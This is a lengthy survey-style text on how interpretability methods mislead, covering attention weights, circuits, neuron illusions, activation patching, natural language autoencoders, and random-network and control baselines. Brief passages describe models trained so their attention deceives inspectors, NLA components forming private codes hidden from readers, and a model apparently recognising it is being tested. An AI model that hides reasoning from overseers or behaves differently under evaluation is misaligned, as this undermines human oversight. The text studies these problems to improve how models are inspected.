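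Some of BERT's attention heads mainly link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues measured how well these attention patterns matched syntax trees. The match improved abruptly after about 20,000 training steps, and accuracy on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, rose sharply soon afterwards. The order suggests that syntactic attention helps with grammar, but something else could have caused both changes.

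They therefore trained other copies with an extra term:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × (sum of the highest attention weights between grammatically related words)

A positive λ discourages syntactic attention and a negative one encourages it. The table gives averages over three runs after 100,000 steps. The second column covers GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks.

| Syntactic attention | BLiMP | GLUE | Word-prediction loss |
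|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 74% | 74% | 1.77 |
| Encouraged throughout | 74% | 59% | 2.39 |
| Suppressed throughout | 67% | 69% | 2.02 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 75% | 74% | 1.75 |

Suppressing syntactic attention in BERT lowered its BLiMP accuracy by 7 points. It also worsened GLUE scores and word prediction, but encouraging syntactic attention worsened both even more and left BLiMP accuracy unchanged. This suggests that the effect on grammar was at least partly specific rather than a result of general damage. The penalty used for suppression could still have lowered BLiMP accuracy by keeping BERT from attending to useful words, whatever role syntax plays in its computations.

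Chen and colleagues conclude that BERT needs syntactic attention to develop grammatical ability. That is too strong, because the model without it still scores 67% where guessing gives 50%, and the drop is only about twice its standard error. A more cautious reading is that BERT learns grammar less well without this kind of attention.

Extra syntactic attention brought no further gain, and the amount of syntactic attention didn't correlate with the model's abilities across ordinary training runs with different random seeds. Both results make sense if BERT needs a certain amount of syntactic attention and every normal run reaches it.

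## How can an explanation look right and miss the mechanism?

Chen and colleagues' results fit more than one explanation of what syntactic attention does for BERT. An explanation can fit every observation and make sense to readers, yet describe something the model doesn't do, or only one of several things it does. Researchers have argued about this problem longest for attention weights.

### Different attention, same prediction

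In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. These networks read a text word by word, here in both directions, and produce a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer then averages the hidden states, and the prediction depends on that average.

One of these networks judged a film review to be negative and put a large weight on "waste" in "what a waste of time". Jain and Wallace found another set of weights, concentrated on "was", that gave the same prediction. Even shuffling the original weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006.

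Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explained predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction. Neither expectation held consistently. On IMDb, a collection of film reviews, the weights had a Kendall correlation of 0.37 with gradient scores and about 0.30 with leave-one-out. Kendall's correlation is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 0.37 means agreement on about 69% of pairs. On most datasets, gradients and leave-one-out agreed much better with each other than either did with attention.

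This is probably because a recurrent network's hidden state for "was" also contains information about the words around it, including "waste". If the hidden states for three words contribute the numbers 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9 to the prediction, any attention weights will give an average between 1.9 and 2.1. When Jain and Wallace used a simpler network that computes each hidden state from one word alone, the correlation with gradients on IMDb rose to about 0.65.

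Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had set the attention weights by hand, separately for each text, and that the trained network would never have produced them. Such alternative weights are also easy to find, because an average IMDb review has 179 tokens, each with its own weight, and the weights only have to add up to one and reproduce one number. That leaves 177 independent ways to change the weights without changing the output.

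Wiegreffe and Pinter began by checking whether the networks needed attention at all. On two news datasets, giving every word the same weight lowered the F1 score by less than 0.01, so they dropped these datasets from the debate. On the others, they trained a second network, the adversary, to copy the first one's predictions while attending to different words:

loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention

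A larger λ pushes the adversary's attention further from the original model's. The adversary's attention weights come from one network that has to work on every text, unlike Jain and Wallace's weights.

Finally, they trained a simple model that processes each word separately and weights the words by attention weights from another network. The simple model should do well if those weights are high for informative words. The table shows F1 scores. SST contains short sentences from film reviews, and the two medical tasks use hospital discharge summaries.

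| Task | Network with its own attention | Network with equal weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, network's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

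The network's own attention weights helped the simple model on every task, while the adversary's weights did much worse on every task except anemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention captures some real information about which words matter.

A word can be informative without being the network's source of information. "Waste", for example, would help almost any classifier of film reviews. The IMDb adversary's attention differed from the original network's by 0.615 on a scale that ends at 0.69, and the simple model did poorly with those weights, yet the adversary itself had an F1 score of 0.905. It evidently used information in the hidden states of other words. On diabetes, a similar shift in attention lowered the adversary's own score to 0.690, which is worse than with equal weights. A few words often settle that diagnosis, so attending to them matters more.

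The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their adversaries should worry anyone who wants attention to give the one faithful explanation, and they mainly defend attention as a plausible explanation. The problem may also be smaller outside classification. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the adversary method failed to produce different attention patterns on question answering and inference. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) compares only the "effective" part of the weights, the part that can influence the prediction. When an adversary's predictions were close to the original model's, its effective weights were close too. Some of the alternative explanations may therefore differ only in ways that don't affect the prediction.

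*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) describes a way to train models so that the attention weights they actually produce would deceive someone inspecting them. People found the resulting attention maps more believable than those from an adversarial model trained only to attend differently. This is a good reason to follow Jacovi and Goldberg in keeping human approval out of tests of faithfulness.

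### Two circuits for one task

Circuits can have the same problem. Suppose a tiny network with three neurons should answer yes only when two inputs, x and y, are both 1. It adds the outputs of the first two neurons, subtracts the output of the third, and answers yes if the total is above 0.5.

| Inputs | Neuron 1: both are 1 | Neuron 2: at least one is 1 | Neuron 3: exactly one is 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
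| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0, or 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Neuron 1 alone gives the right answer to every input, and so do neurons 2 and 3 together without neuron 1. These two circuits calculate the answer differently, but each reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly. A researcher who found one and stopped looking would have missed half of the mechanism.

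Measuring the total after an ablation would reveal the mistake, since it falls from 2 to 1, but measuring accuracy wouldn't, because the network still answers correctly with only one of the two circuits. Similar redundancy may be why Li and Subramani's two search methods returned such different circuits for the same task, although errors in estimating each component's effect could also explain the difference.

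### The neuron that seemed to detect songs

Researchers often infer what a neuron does from the inputs that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this with neuron 221 in BERT's last layer in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. Among 164,246 Quora questions, several of those that activated the neuron most asked about the meaning of a song, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". But in Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates, such as 15 September 1940. In novels, the top sentences described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

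To see how common this was, two annotators looked for shared patterns in sets of ten sentences from four text collections. Some sets contained the sentences that most activated a neuron. Others contained the sentences furthest along a random direction, which mixes all 768 coordinates of the hidden state arbitrarily. The rest contained randomly drawn sentences, and the annotators didn't know which sets these were.

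| Source of the ten sentences | Number of sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random draw | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Random directions seemed as meaningful as neurons, so finding a pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is very weak evidence that the neuron has a special role. The patterns also depended on the text, and neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four text collections.

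A map shows how this can happen. The ten northernmost villages in Italy are all Alpine, and the ten northernmost in Australia are all tropical. Each list has a theme because places close together tend to be alike, but "north" means neither "Alpine" nor "tropical". Bolukbasi and colleagues found that BERT likewise places similar sentences close together, and that it places the four collections in different regions. A simple classifier could usually tell which collection a sentence came from.

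Ten sentences out of 164,246 are also only 0.006% of the data. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the whole range of activations by checking whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This was true of 27% of the word–neuron pairs in novels and 23% in Wikipedia passages, but only about 6% changed in the same direction in both. About 3% would do so if the two collections were unrelated. So some neurons seem to track something that holds across different kinds of text, though far fewer than a single collection would suggest.

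Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing interpretations on several datasets. An interpretation that holds on only one may still help explain accuracy on a benchmark of similar text, but it gives little reason to expect the same behaviour on other text.

### A patch that opens an unused path

Activation patching tests whether an activation can change the answer, which looking at top sentences cannot do. Because a component may carry several kinds of information, researchers sometimes patch only one direction within it. If v is a direction of length one and p is an activation's dot product with v, the patch is:

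patched activation = original activation + (p of the other run − p of the original run) × v

Suppose part of a model's state is a pair of numbers (a, b). The value of a is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but later layers don't use it. The value of b is 0 for every sentence, although later layers would make "bake" more likely if b were 1. The model's choice of verb depends only on other components.

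Now a researcher patches from a plural sentence, (1, 0), into a singular one, (−1, 0), along v = (1, 1)/√2. The dot products are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so they differ by √2, and the patch adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1):

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, so the model switches to "bake", although no ordinary sentence produces (0, 1). The patch combined two unrelated things, the difference between the sentences in a and the effect of b on the answer, which makes v look as if it carries the subject's number. Patching a alone would give (1, 0), which later layers would not use, and patching b alone would replace 0 with 0.

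Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, found a case like this in the smallest version of GPT-2. Like Huang and colleagues, they used sentences about Mary and John in which the right answer is the name that appears only once. To find a direction that carries the position of the repeated name, they trained one to change the model's answer as much as possible when patched. They did this once inside the feed-forward block of layer 8 and once in the hidden state after that layer. They then removed the part of each direction that later weights multiply by zero, which corresponds to *a* in the example.

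The table shows how much the model's preference for the right name fell, as a percentage of the original preference. At 100% the model has no preference, and above 100% it prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Fall in preference | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
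| Whole hidden state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole block slightly strengthened the preference for the right name, but patching one direction within the block removed almost half of that preference. Most of the direction's effect disappeared when its ignored part was removed. The direction in the hidden state kept most of its effect in the same test. It also agrees with earlier work on how GPT-2 does this task, so Makelov and colleagues regard it as a genuine success.

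They think the same problem explains a puzzle about editing facts. Earlier researchers had found they could change a fact by editing a layer's weights, whether or not that layer stored the fact. The edit may work by opening a path that the model wasn't using.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that this way of identifying illusions also rejects good explanations. Their example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input x. The units have the values (x, 0, x), and the network multiplies them by 0, 2 and 1 and adds the results, so the third unit carries the answer. Patching along that unit from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 5. Removing the part of the direction that the network ignores lowers the output to 1.8. That leaves 20% of the effect, so this method would count the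 third unit as an illusion.

That figure depends on whether the direction is rescaled after part of it is removed. Removing part of a direction shortens it, which weakens the patch. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales what remains to length one, and expect this to make the supposed illusion worse, but the arithmetic gives the opposite result. The second row below shows a direction that does act through the unused second unit.

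| Direction | Output after patching | Ignored part removed | Ignored part removed, then rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1), the third unit | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2, which uses the second unit | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

The good direction looks worse than the bad one without rescaling, and both pass the test after rescaling. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can't define an illusion, though for a somewhat different reason than they give.

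The example is weaker evidence about GPT-2. The toy network has one output number, so every direction becomes the same one after removal and rescaling. A feed-forward block has hundreds of outputs, so the test can distinguish directions there. Patching the whole component separates the two cases better, because it produces the full effect in the toy network and none in GPT-2's block. Even this check could fail if two parts of a component cancelled each other out, but a part with a much larger effect than the whole is a good reason for suspicion.

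Wu and colleagues also question how many researchers would have been fooled. Only 4.2% of answers changed, which they would call a failure to find anything. They point out that lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the model's preference without changing its answer. They also object that Makelov and colleagues fitted their directions for facts to a single pair of facts and tested them on the same pair. Makelov and colleagues agree that the effect is strongest with little data. Testing a direction on new examples and counting changed answers would prevent many of these mistakes, but studies that report only the change in preference could still make them.

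Wu and colleagues prefer to call such directions discoveries about the network's structure. That may be right if the question is what a network could be made to do. But a benchmark score depends on what the network did on the test items, so a path that none of those items uses doesn't help explain the score.

### Explanations in plain English

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, described how Anthropic turns activations into readable text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation h and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor sees only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation. The verbalizer's reward is essentially the negative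 of the squared error:

reward = −‖h − reconstructed h‖²

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained. It is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 if the reconstruction is perfect. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This reward does not require the text to be true, or even readable. To keep it readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train the verbalizer on summaries of texts written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalise it for departing too far from that style.

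Explanations became more useful for predicting known facts about the input and the model's behaviour, though some gains were small. On a set of classification questions, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French hardly affected reconstruction, so the wording probably didn't carry a hidden code between the two models.

They also tested whether the contents of an explanation affected the model. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet that it would normally end with "rabbit", they changed the explanation to be about a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the model rhymed with the new animal or with "house". A second experiment is more convincing, because adding a vector that represents a mouse might make any model write "mouse". The prompt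 in that experiment asked for an odd number but indicated that even numbers would be rewarded. Replacing "reward" with "penalty" in the explanation led the model to choose odd numbers more often, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers.

Yet many statements in the explanations were false. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives an example from the couplet in which the explanation quotes "Wearing my white jacket", a phrase that isn't in the prompt. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were right, but only 28% of claims about names and other entities and 24% of claims about details. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more often true. Deleting true claims also hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect varied too much to identify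 individual errors.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The input text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims in the NLAs' explanations. Yet a language model that read only an explanation could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. One text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly indicated that the text was about someone's real name, but included "Kristopher Ellis" and two other invented details.

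These percentages overstate how often the explanations are wrong about the model, because a model can represent something that isn't in the text, such as a rhyme it is about to use. But that is unlikely to account for invented names and quotations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues trained three NLAs themselves, unsupported claims and writing errors increased as reconstruction improved. The difference may come from the models or from how each team counted errors, but neither team found that better reconstruction made the explanations more truthful.

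Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests whether a text is enough to identify an activation, and that a false description can be enough. The nickname "Tiny", for example, can identify a very tall man to his friends. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev, whose explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mainly as a sign that the training worked and did not conclude that the descriptions were good.

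*How robust are natural language autoencoders* trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from ordinary summaries and the other from deliberately false ones.

| Starting summaries | Variance explained | Plausible claims before reconstruction training | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs reconstructed activations almost equally well, though one wrote about ten times as many plausible claims. This is perhaps partly because even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA trained to describe only the end of the text scored 0.67 on reconstruction, so a high score may mostly reflect information about how the text ended.

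Individual claims seem to matter little to the reconstruction score. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time in explanations of Qwen2.5-7B's activations, and only about 2% of the changes noticeably worsened the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher, because the same kind of test missed most cases of a topic that the activation was known to contain. Still, the reconstruction stayed good when the explanations were paraphrased and became much worse when their content words were hidden, so it depended mainly on the general subject.

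In small artificial settings, where Dingeto knew exactly what each activation contained, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, which were false statements that the reconstruction relied on. With an independently trained reconstructor, changing these statements affected the reconstruction far less, while changing true ones still affected it. Replacing the reconstructor is therefore a useful way to check for such codes, but it can't show that a claim describes what the model goes on to compute.

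Anthropic advises reading explanations for themes and confirming those themes by other methods. This approach helped researchers work out why an early version of Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian. The explanations suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker, and researchers then found faulty training data with translated questions and untranslated answers. In a separate test, an automated investigator had to discover why a model had been trained to behave oddly. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one.

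Claims about what a model believes are harder to confirm. Anthropic reports signs that Claude recognised a test on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. Researchers applied the NLA to 50 tokens of each response and counted the response as showing recognition if any explanation mentioned a test. If each explanation had an independent 0.6% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, these errors alone would produce a rate of 26%.

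Constant error of this kind can't fully explain the result, since the rate was below 1% in ordinary conversations. The rate also tended to fall when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test questions to look more like real requests. But the rewriting changed the text as well as any belief the model had about it. An NLA that only recognised the format of a benchmark question would show the same fall, even if the model never used that information when answering.

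## Would the same explanation appear in an untrained network?

A method can produce a convincing explanation of a trained model that has nothing to do with what the model learned. One way to check is to apply the method to a network of the same design with random weights (a null, in statistical terms). If a probe is 80% accurate on the trained network and 79% accurate on the random one, the 80% is weak evidence that training gave the model whatever the probe detects.

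### A dead salmon and a random BERT

A well-known warning about missing nulls comes from brain scanning. Stanford Law School's *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis* (2009) describes how researchers scanned a dead Atlantic salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it what emotion each person was feeling. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to respond. These analyses test thousands of small volumes separately. With 45,000 volumes and a threshold of p < 0.001, chance alone produces about 45 apparent responses.

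In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025, revised November 2026), Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues argue that interpretability has the same problem. They trained linear probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using BERT's hidden states, averaged over each text. They did the same with 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and calculated p-values with the formula that Kadir and Sonntag used for random sets of heads. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than those on the random copies. With 100 copies and a threshold of 0.05, this means that at least five random copies matched or beat the trained BERT at each layer. The later layers came closer to significance.

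The comparison with the salmon is a little unfair, because the fish's responses were chance fluctuations, whereas the probe correctly classified reviews it hadn't been trained on. A random network still gives "waste" and "wonderful" different vectors, so the average probably preserves some record of which words a review contains, and a probe can learn which words are negative. The random BERT did contain information about sentiment, but it would be a mistake to attribute that information to training.

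Even when the null includes networks with fully random weights, a test with a threshold of 0.05 lets through up to 5% of random networks, so Méloux and colleagues overstate the case when they write that no dead salmon can remain. Testing BERT's 12 layers separately raises this rate to as much as 46% for passing at least one test, if the tests are independent. The salmon study was about this mistake of running many tests without correcting for them.

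### Explanations as statistical estimates

Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as an estimate, like an average calculated from a survey. Researchers would first state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they measure error. The best explanation is then the one with the lowest expected error:

expected error = average over questions of the difference between the network's answer and the explanation's answer

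If even the best explanation has a large error, the researchers were considering the wrong kind of explanation. If several do equally well, they should report all of them.

Which explanations fit the three-neuron network in the previous section depends on the questions we ask about it. If we ask only how the network answers each input, neuron 1 alone makes no errors, and neither do neurons 2 and 3 together. But if we force neuron 1 to output 1 when both inputs are 0, the total becomes 1 and the network answers yes. The circuit made of neurons 2 and 3 still predicts no, so this intervention rules it out. Forcing neuron 2 to output 1 rules out neuron 1 alone in the same way. Méloux and colleagues prove a similar result for a network with two redundant paths, but they note that in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the candidate explanations.

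They also answer several objections. One is that better methods would be preferable to more statistics. They reply that many recent improvements, such as amnesic probing and random baselines, were statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. The tests also need not take much computation, since 20 random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05. They exempt exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses. Researchers could still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation, but the proposal makes that choice visible.

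### Random labels for probes

A probe may also succeed because it learned the task from its own training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, test for this by keeping the network and randomising the labels. For part-of-speech tagging, their control task gives each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random. The word keeps that tag wherever it appears, so "bake" might always count as a preposition. Grammar is no help with these labels, and the probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang then calculate:

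selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They applied this to the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 units can memorise arbitrary labels nearly as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. When the task was to find each word's head in a syntax tree, a probe of this type scored slightly higher on the control task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

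Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, which helps a probe memorise.

The labels in a control task are random, but each depends only on the word, and hidden states usually contain information about the word. Control accuracy therefore depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the method on these grounds. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Judged by this gap, called selectivity, it would have been the worst of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite.

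A control also rules out only the shortcut it reproduces. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Success was more common for states early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position. The control probes therefore used labels shuffled among states at the same position. Assigning each word a random label would not have controlled for position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

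### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Researchers often judge sparse autoencoders by whether their features make sense. A language model describes each feature from text that activates it, and a language model then judges whether marked tokens in other text fit the description. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. The descriptions often scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models, though the trained models had a clearer lead at the smallest sizes.

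Scores fell to near chance only when Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding in a trained model with fresh random noise, so the same word never had the same vector twice. A random network apparently needs only consistent embeddings to produce features that are easy to describe. Many of these features respond to a single word, such as "small" or "tasks".

To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

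entropy = −Σ p(token) × log₂ p(token)

Here p(token) is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on that token. A feature that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to four words has an entropy of 2. Entropy rose in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random ones. The noise-fed model had the highest entropy, but no description fitted its features, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of learning. Only the trained models had features that responded to many words and still matched their descriptions.

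Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the autoencoder. These partly randomised autoencoders nearly matched ordinary ones on descriptions (0.87 against 0.90), on predicting concepts from single features (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

The features were less random than these figures suggest. In the baseline that did best overall, each feature's direction started out random but could move during training as long as its cosine with the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. Such a direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its starting point. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional hidden states typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the features could still learn a lot. With directions fixed completely, one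 type of autoencoder explained 58% of the variance instead of 85%, and another scored about 0.6 on editing facts instead of 0.73. The exception was predicting concepts, where fixed random directions matched the ordinary autoencoder at one setting, with both scoring 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

Both teams present their results as criticism of the scores and don't conclude that sparse autoencoders learn nothing.

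Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined the scores in SAEBench, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. Chanin ran each test five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds, and calculated how far apart two single-run scores must be before the difference is probably real:

smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × standard deviation ≈ 3.93 × standard deviation

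| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting concepts from five features, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automatic descriptions | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

Targeted probe perturbation removes the features most closely linked to one class, such as a profession, and checks whether a probe for that class loses more accuracy than probes for other classes. Two autoencoders that score 0.09 and 0.15 on this test could easily be equally good. When the test removed 500 features, scores fell as the autoencoder trained, so an untrained autoencoder would have scored higher than a trained one. Another test, which measures how well removing features corrects a biased probe, had the same fault.

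Even the better tests were poor at distinguishing similar autoencoders. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each, and only seven of 34 measures reliably detected differences between the variants beyond random variation. Four of those seven measured only reconstruction.

Automatic descriptions gave consistent scores, but Heap and colleagues' results suggest that a test can be consistent without measuring what training contributed. Chanin couldn't check these scores against autoencoders of known quality because the artificial data for that check contained no text to describe.

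### Scoring descriptions without reading them

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found a further problem with automatic descriptions. On Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, the software that builds test items marks only the most strongly activating tokens in positive examples. But it sets the number of marks in negative examples by counting every token that activates the feature at all. As a result, negative examples averaged 3.6 marks and positive ones 1.9.

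Chen wrote a rule that counts the marks and ignores the description and the text. On 500 features of GPT-2 small, the rule reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positive and negative examples) of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language models given the descriptions. Chen had supplied the rule with the number of marks in the negative examples. A version without this information scored 0.902 on another 500 features, compared with 0.844 for the language models, but on a small set of Gemma features its lead was too uncertain to show that it performed better.

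This resembles the hypothesis-only classifiers in natural language inference, but those classifiers were trained on data that contained the clues. Chen, by contrast, found no sign that the language models judging descriptions used the number of marks, and removing the clue didn't change the average score of the one model Chen retested. Chen also didn't find that such clues had changed which features ranked highest, so published comparisons may still be right.

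Chen proposes two conditions for treating a score as evidence about a description. The scorer must beat every rule that ignores the description, and it must not beat those rules when given a different feature's description. The first condition seems stricter than necessary. A scorer that reaches 0.84 with the right descriptions and 0.50 with shuffled ones must be using the descriptions, even if a rule that only counts marks would score 0.97.

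The study's most convincing positive result is a comparison of this kind. A commercial model called Jev predicted how strongly each token in ordinary text would activate a feature. Its predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 on average when it had the right description, and at 0.013 when it had a shuffled one.

### Two methods and their assumptions

In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) set out to study how language models represent abstractions, such as the fact that a Labradoodle is a dog. They tried two established methods, concluded that both had failed, and traced each failure to an assumption.

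Abdelhalim and colleagues began by reading relations between words from attention weights. This assumes that the hidden state at the position of "dog" still represents "dog" in later layers, but by the middle layers the hidden state's cosine similarity to the original embedding had fallen substantially. Attention maps also continued to look linguistically structured after the researchers shuffled the embeddings, swapped positions or added noise.

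The second observation is a useful baseline, though it comes without a measure of how structured the maps looked. The first is weaker evidence, because a layer could transform a vector until it no longer resembles the embedding and still preserve which word it came from. Context mixing makes raw attention weights hard to interpret, but methods such as Value Zeroing and ALTI were designed to measure it.

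The other method, property inference, trains a simple model to predict from a word's embedding the properties people have listed for that word, such as whether it names something with four legs. Researchers often assume that successful prediction means the embedding contains the corresponding knowledge. Abdelhalim and colleagues repeated the test with shuffled properties. They also estimated the highest possible score by predicting each set of properties from itself. The first two rows below show F1 scores, and the third shows rank correlations.

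| Collection | Real properties | Highest possible | Shuffled properties | Highest possible when shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Buchanan | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Binder | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.59 |

Real properties scored at least 2.4 times as high as shuffled ones in every collection and came closer to the highest possible score, which contradicts their description of the two sets of scores as nearly the same. Pure noise scored only 0.01, so the shuffled results show that part of the score comes from how the properties are distributed, but they don't show that all of it does.

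In another test, Abdelhalim and colleagues replaced correct categories with random ones, and the McRae score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. They conclude that the method is insensitive to meaning, but the score covers all of a word's properties, most of which were still correct. A separate score for the categories would have shown whether the conclusion is right.

### What an untrained network already contains

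A method that finds the same information in a trained and an untrained network may be right about both, because an untrained network still carries information about its input. In *No Training Required* (2019), random sentence encoders were competitive with trained ones on probing tasks that mainly required detecting certain words. Heap and colleagues likewise suggest that a sparse autoencoder may be faithfully describing the simple processing that a random network performs.

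The processing in a random network can be surprisingly useful. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained only the embedding layers of transformers and left all the other weights random. The resulting models could add decimal numbers, check whether parentheses balanced and recall associations. Training the embeddings helped, but only by making use of what the random layers already computed.

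When Méloux and colleagues probed BERT for parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. They warn against concluding that the other layers lack part-of-speech information, since much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives passing through random layers.

This reply defends the method's accuracy, but the finding still doesn't explain benchmark scores. A random network should score about 50% on BLiMP. If a probe works equally well on that network and on one that scores 80%, its result can't explain the 30-point difference. Both networks distinguish "sister" from "sisters", and that information may still be necessary for the higher score, but the difference must come from something that training changed, such as how the network uses the information.

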